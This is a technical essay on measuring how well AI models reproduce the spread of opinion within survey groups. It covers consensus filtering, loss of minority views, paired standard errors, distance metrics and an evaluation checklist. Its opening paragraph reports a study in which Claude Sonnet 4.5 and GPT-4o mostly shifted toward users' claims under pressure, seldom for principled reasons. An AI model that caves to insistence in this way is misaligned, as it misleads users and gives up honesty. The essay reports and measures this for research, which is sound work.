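The researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which the user makes a claim, asks for support and then insists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time, and coders judged only 18.4% of its changes of position to be principled. It scored 0.21 on average. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, scored 0.14.

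Those figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, and moving towards a correct claim is not a serious fault. The sample is also small, and the researchers wrote all the prompts. Claude scored 0.34 on disputes that evidence could settle and 0.14 on personal ones, where it had no external evidence to cite. In survey-based answers, a recorded figure may provide that evidence. If a woman who rejects homosexual parents insists that women like her agree, the assistant can respect her opinion and still repeat that about seven in ten don't.

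### Objections to stating the split

Giving two views equal space creates false balance. It makes a 70/30 split look even and distorts a 95/5 split more. Stating the percentages mostly solves this, but it doesn't help with questions of fact, where a popular error can pass for a reasonable view. If 30% of a group believe that vaccines cause autism, the model should report that figure when asked "what do people like me think?", but not as a counterweight when asked "do vaccines cause autism?". Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for showing disagreement may produce an empty "some say X, others say Y", whether or not anyone holds the other view.

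An answer that covers every view in a divided group can be too long. One question in OvertonBench, about firing government workers, produced 19 clusters, and few users would want to read 19 positions. For a two-way split, an assistant can give the figures in one sentence and the reasons in perhaps two more. When opinion splits more ways, it could describe the views held by at least one person in ten and mention that there are others. Any such cutoff hides small minorities within the group, so users need an easy way to ask for the rest. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that making disagreement visible shifts work onto users, some of whom have little time or expertise.

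*Harmful views.* A lesbian in a Catholic town could ask the same question, and she may find it painful to read about the 30%. But she would be asking about the people around her, so leaving out the 30% would misinform her. An assistant can report how common a view is without arguing for it, and can wait until she asks to give the reasons for it. Her case is also another argument against using random draws in advice, because they would sometimes give her the hostile view without any context.

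The survey didn't record people's reasons for their answers. Wu and Bodhwani note that matching the frequency of people's answers doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons. Jang and colleagues found that simulated debaters produced varied arguments for both sides even though their opinions didn't match the public's, and suggest using models to identify arguments instead of simulating a population. So the assistant should take the share of people holding each view from the survey and present the arguments as ones that people commonly make, without attributing them to her group.

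There is also no neutral judge of whether an assistant has changed its mind for a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their coding rules favour quotable evidence and could count an assistant's deference to lived experience or oral tradition as giving in. They propose reporting how scores differ between judges with different standards, which seems better than reporting an average that hides those differences.

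### When one agreed answer is enough

Training a model only on consensus is defensible for factual questions about customs, such as whether guests take off their shoes or how to address a friend's grandmother. Someone who asks wants to know what is usual. The people surveyed are reporting a shared practice, which they can describe correctly even if they dislike it. If one in ten gives a different answer, a mistake is a likely explanation.

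The same goes for norms that hardly anyone contests, such as not pushing into a queue. An assistant that presented two sides would invent a controversy, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that inventing differences between groups on such questions amplifies stereotypes. The developer still needs enough respondents to know that the agreement is real.

Some questions about custom, such as who should wear a headscarf or whether a widow may remarry, seem factual but may have a usual answer that many members of the community reject. It helps to ask whether a person who departs from a custom is making a mistake or rejecting the custom. A foreigner who keeps his shoes on has made a mistake. A widow who remarries against her family's wishes is rejecting the custom, so the model should answer a question like hers with the distribution of views in the group.

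### What to say when there are no figures

After consensus filtering, a model can only guess a divided group's views from similar profiles, and current models do this poorly. In the Korean study, when the survey showed that one demographic group favoured a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

The model therefore needs to distinguish three situations, each with its own reply:

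| What the developer knows | What the assistant should tell the user |
|---|---|
| The group agrees | The answer, with the number of people behind it |
| The group is divided | The shares, or at least that opinion is split |
| Nobody asked, or too few people answered | That it has no reliable figures for this group |

DVMap's filter merges the last two rows. Developers who kept the removed cells can use them as training examples whose correct answer is "this group is divided", or have the assistant respond to a user's question by looking up the share of respondents who gave each answer. Cells with one or two respondents belong in the bottom row unless pooling gives a usable estimate. If the removed cells weren't kept, the assistant can only explain that its data leave out questions on which people with the same profile disagreed, so a missing figure may mean disagreement. It shouldn't report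 that "there is no consensus", because it doesn't know whether that is true of any particular question.

The assistant may not know which group a user means by "people like me", which could be Catholics, mothers or people in her town. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they often attributed traits to users without support. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, and most of the unsupported traits were invented. An assistant can ask the user which group she means. If it has figures only for a broader group, it can give those and name the group: "I don't have numbers for married Catholic women your age, but among Catholics in your country about two thirds agree."

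## Test the model for lost disagreement

A test can miss the loss of disagreement if the developer has filtered the test data too, as Zhu and colleagues did for DVMap's main test. No cell in that test contains two respondents who disagree, so a model can't score higher by predicting that a group is divided.

Filtering also makes a test easier, because it removes minority answers more often than majority ones. If groups divide 70 to 30 and have two respondents each, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 84% on the answers that pass the filter, instead of 70% on all answers. The effect on DVMap's test is smaller, since most of its cells probably have only one respondent. If 70% of the test answers came from cells with one respondent and the rest from cells with two, the same model would score about 74%.

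On a filtered test, even the log score can rank an overconfident model above an accurate one. The table shows scores for both kinds of forecast for these groups. Higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Log score on all answers | Log score on answers that pass, five respondents per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | −0.61 | −0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | −1.39 | −0.08 |

### Could the filter's gain be chance?

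Strict filtering raised accuracy from 46.5% to 47.9% in DVMap's ablation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to judge such a gap. A model that answers a share $s$ of $n$ items correctly has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is about 0.63 percentage points for each version on 6,240 items. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

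$$\sqrt{0.632^2 + 0.631^2} \approx 0.89 \text{ points}.$$

The gain of 1.4 points is then about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% range runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.2.

But both versions answered the same items, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. A paired test uses this. If $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores on individual items, the standard error becomes

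$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the standard error falls to 0.63 points, and the gain is 2.2 standard errors. Any correlation above about 0.36 would put the gain past the threshold. A correlation that high seems likely, since both versions started from the same model and shared most of their training data.

Clustering, however, can increase the standard error. One profile can supply up to 16 items, so the test may contain as few as 390 profiles, and a model that misjudges a person on one question may misjudge them on others. In three evaluations that Miller examined, accounting for clustering raised the standard error by 10%, 88% and 205%. If clustering doubled the paired standard error here, the gain would be only 1.1 standard errors.

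This calculation takes minutes if you have both versions' answers to each item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once, which suits an ablation with six versions. None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs.

### Compare the model with a simple rule

DVMap's main comparison includes only language models. It has no baseline that answers each question with the most common answer in each country. Without one, it's hard to know whether 48.6% accuracy reflects any knowledge of how profiles relate to values.

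*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), another study of the World Values Survey, gives a rough idea of what such a rule might score. Across 31 questions and respondents from 14 countries, 49.98% of people's answers matched the most common human choice. A score near 50% may therefore require very little knowledge of individuals. This doesn't show that the rule would beat DVMap, because the two studies used different questions and countries.

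Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They prompted four models, two from Anthropic and two from Meta, to answer as people with given demographics. They also built a lookup table from respondents outside the test, which returned the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On 16 World Values Survey questions across 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table. On American attitudes, the models at best tied with the lookup table and did worse than ordinary statistical models. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't close the gap.

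Those models weren't trained on survey answers, so DVMap may do better. Zhu and colleagues could have used their random forest as a baseline, but they didn't report how accurately it predicts people's answers.

### What a distance leaves out

Accuracy can't tell whether a model knows how a group divides, so researchers also compare distributions. With $p_k$ for the real share of answer $k$ and $q_k$ for the predicted one, total variation is

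$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "agree" for "agree strongly" costs as much as mistaking it for "disagree strongly". Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. For options one step apart, it is

$$W(p,q) = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of people who chose option $k$ or an earlier one. Some researchers divide the result by the length of the scale, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

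Wu and Bodhwani use the example of a group whose answers divide 70/20/10. If a model predicts 70/30/0, the total variation is only 0.1, because a tenth of the answers would have to change, yet the model predicts that nobody gives the answer chosen by one person in ten. The table adds two other predictions. It also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each prediction from the real shares, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

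| Prediction for a 70/20/10 group | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30/0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.057 | infinite |
| 60/30/10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 80/20/0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.052 | infinite |

Total variation and Wasserstein distance give 70/30/0 and 60/30/10 the same score, although the second prediction keeps the smallest minority at its true size. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives them different scores, but the first prediction's 0.057 still looks like a small error on a scale from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for the first prediction because it omits an answer. But it would also be infinite if only one person in a thousand gave that answer, so it doesn't show how large the missing minority is. Whichever distance a developer uses, they also need a separate score for minority answers.

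### Why a good match for a country is weak evidence

Zhu and colleagues report a Wasserstein distance of 0.132 and take it as evidence that DVMap reconstructs the distribution of opinion within groups. They don't state whether they calculated it by cell, question or country, but their other results rule out calculating it by cell. Each test cell has one recorded answer and one predicted answer, so the distance for a cell would be the number of steps between them. DVMap's Likert consistency of 83.9% means its predictions miss by an average of 16.1% of the scale's length, or at least 0.161 steps. The reported distance is lower than that, so they must have pooled answers from many cells before comparing them.

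Pooling allows differences between cells to stand in for differences within them. The model in Wu and Bodhwani's example, which reverses the answers of two equal groups, still matches the overall average. Two other mistaken models would match it too:

| | Yes in first group | Yes in second group | Yes overall | Total variation overall | Total variation in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% | – | – |
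| Model that reverses the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model that sees no difference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Model that makes each group unanimous | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |

The last model removes all disagreement within the groups, yet it has the smallest group-level distance of the three and the best possible accuracy, 80%. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the overall match would find nothing wrong with it.

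For a yes-or-no question, the total variance of the answers has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \sum_g w_g\,p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g w_g\,(p_g-\bar p)^2.$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that says yes, $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, and $\bar p$ is the overall share that says yes. The first sum is disagreement within groups and the second is the difference between them. For the people in the table, the total of 0.25 is 0.16 within groups plus 0.09 between them. For the model that makes each group unanimous, all 0.25 is between groups. The overall distribution determines the total but not how it divides between the two sums.

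Prompted models often overstate how much of the variance in answers lies between groups. Chen and colleagues found that Americans' politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in models' simulated answers. The models exaggerated this share for nearly every combination of question and demographic group, and the larger models were no better. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose which group a campaign should target, they picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases.

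A model's country averages can also be fairly accurate when it can barely predict individuals' opinions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 European Social Survey countries with two small open models, and compared their answers to 42 questions with the real ones. When the prompt contained only sex, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the models' predictions of who held which opinion were almost useless with every version of the prompt. Averaging neighbouring countries' survey results, without a language model, came closer to the real national levels than any of the simulations.

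### How much disagreement models lose

*Aligned but Flattened* offers the closest evidence on training with survey answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 World Values Survey respondents per country, and tested them on 80 others per country. They scored alignment by how close a model's answers were to those of the real people it simulated, and diversity by how much its answers differed between people from different countries.

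Training improved alignment for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. The models' diversity scores were between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and no higher than 10.6 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. Real respondents chose an average of 3.61 different options, while the trained models chose between 1.06 and 1.71. The models mostly moved towards the majority's answer, and the best-aligned Llama model gave it 57.7% of the time, more often than people did.

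On one question, nearly every trained model collapsed to a minority answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but these models always answered "not very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is close to most people's answers. But always answering "somewhat" would have been closer on average, at about 0.62 steps away instead of 0.77, so their suggestion doesn't explain the result.

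These findings are a serious warning for DVMap, but the study used supervised fine-tuning and didn't test GRPO. Its diversity score also compares people in different countries rather than people with the same profile. Some of the collapse could come from recording only the model's most likely answer, which makes even a correctly learned 60/40 split look unanimous.

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce disagreement within a group. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested OpinionGPT, an existing set of small models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of different groups. They compared it with the same base model prompted to play a member of each group, drawing 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. OpinionGPT matched the distribution of answers better for eight of the ten. Prompting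 made the answers too uniform, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated the disagreement.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the relationships between questions. A model can match a group's answers to each of two questions and still misstate how many people hold both views. If 60% of a group support each of two policies, anywhere from 20% to 60% may support both. The researchers calculated how each pair of questions varied together across the ten groups' average answers, and compared the result with the human pattern. Two random halves of the human data had almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.999. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.158 for prompting and 0.090 for OpinionGPT, even though OpinionGPT had done better on the individual questions. The gap between the two methods may not generalise, since the study used ten overlapping groups and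 one small base model, but both fell far short of the human data.

Differences between countries can disappear in the same way without much effect on a distance. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, and take the ratio

$$\text{CDP} = \frac{\text{average divergence between simulated countries}}{\text{average divergence between real countries}}.$$

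A value below 100% means the simulation flattens the differences, and one above 100% means it exaggerates them. To see how sensitive ordinary distances are to flattening, the researchers took real World Values Survey answers from six countries and moved each country's answers 20% of the way towards the average. Only 62% of the divergence remained, which is about what one would expect, because small divergences shrink roughly with the square of the differences, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$. But the change added only 0.5% of the typical distance between language models' answers and real ones. Even giving all six countries the same average distribution added just 9.3%. A test based on distance would therefore rate that simulation as far better than the typical model, although it contains no national differences.

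Chae and colleagues then tested four models with three kinds of prompt on the World Values Survey and a personality test. The most detailed personas had the lowest Jensen–Shannon distance in six of the eight comparisons, but they kept only 14% to 59% of the real divergence between countries. Their attributes were drawn from a list without regard to country, which may have caused some of that loss. Prompts that named only the country exaggerated the divergence, producing 184% to 501% of the real amount. CDP measures only the size of the differences between countries, so two countries could swap opinions without changing it. It also doesn't measure differences within a country.

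The most direct evidence of flattening within groups is older. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared 3,200 Americans with four models run in mid-2023. The study covered 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision, and collected 100 free-text answers per question from each group and from each model playing a member of that group. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

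Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problem because the standard training objective rewards the most likely text. That explanation is doubtful, because that objective is the log score, which rewards a model for matching the true shares. A more likely cause is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which all four models had undergone in some form. Current models may therefore behave differently, so developers should test the one they plan to use.

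### A checklist for the test

1. Set aside whole profiles before filtering, and filter only the training data. Use the log score on each held-out person's answer, which works even in cells with one respondent. Report results separately for single respondents, for larger cells that agree and for cells that divide. The retention audit shows which questions need the closest look.

2. Compare the model with each country's most common answer, and with a regression or random forest that uses the same attributes. The noise ceiling gives the upper limit. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately, so that they don't pass for wrong opinions.

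3. Publish the number of respondents in each cell and the uncertainty of each result. Even a perfect model doesn't get a distance of zero, because the survey reached only some of the group. If a group divides 70/30, the average total variation between its true shares and a random sample is about 0.11 with ten respondents, 0.07 with thirty and 0.04 with a hundred. Use paired standard errors to compare models, and allow for people who answered several questions.

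4. Score minority answers separately. For each answer that at least 10% of a group gives, divide the model's probability by the real share. The 70/30/0 prediction scores 0 on the smallest minority, and 60/30/10 scores 1. This needs large groups or pooled estimates, because an answer with a true share of 10% has a standard error of 5.5 points in a cell of thirty, and has a 4% chance of not appearing at all.

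5. Measure variation within groups as well as between them, and compare both with the human figures. Report the worst-served group alongside the average, with a range, since the lowest score may belong to a very small group.

6. State how the model's percentages were obtained. The probabilities it gives to answer letters, the results of repeated sampling and the percentages it writes out can all differ. Name both ends of every numerical scale in words, because the models in Wang's study sometimes ranked countries backwards when the prompt gave only numbers.

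7. Include questions on which groups agree. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the model's distance from a group's real answers with and without the group's description in the prompt:

$$\Delta_g = D(\text{without description}, \text{people}) - D(\text{with description}, \text{people}).$$

A positive value means the description improved the prediction. If nearly everyone in every group says that family is very important, adding "Catholic" or "retired" to the prompt should leave the prediction almost unchanged. A clearly negative value on such a question means the model predicts a difference between groups that does not exist.
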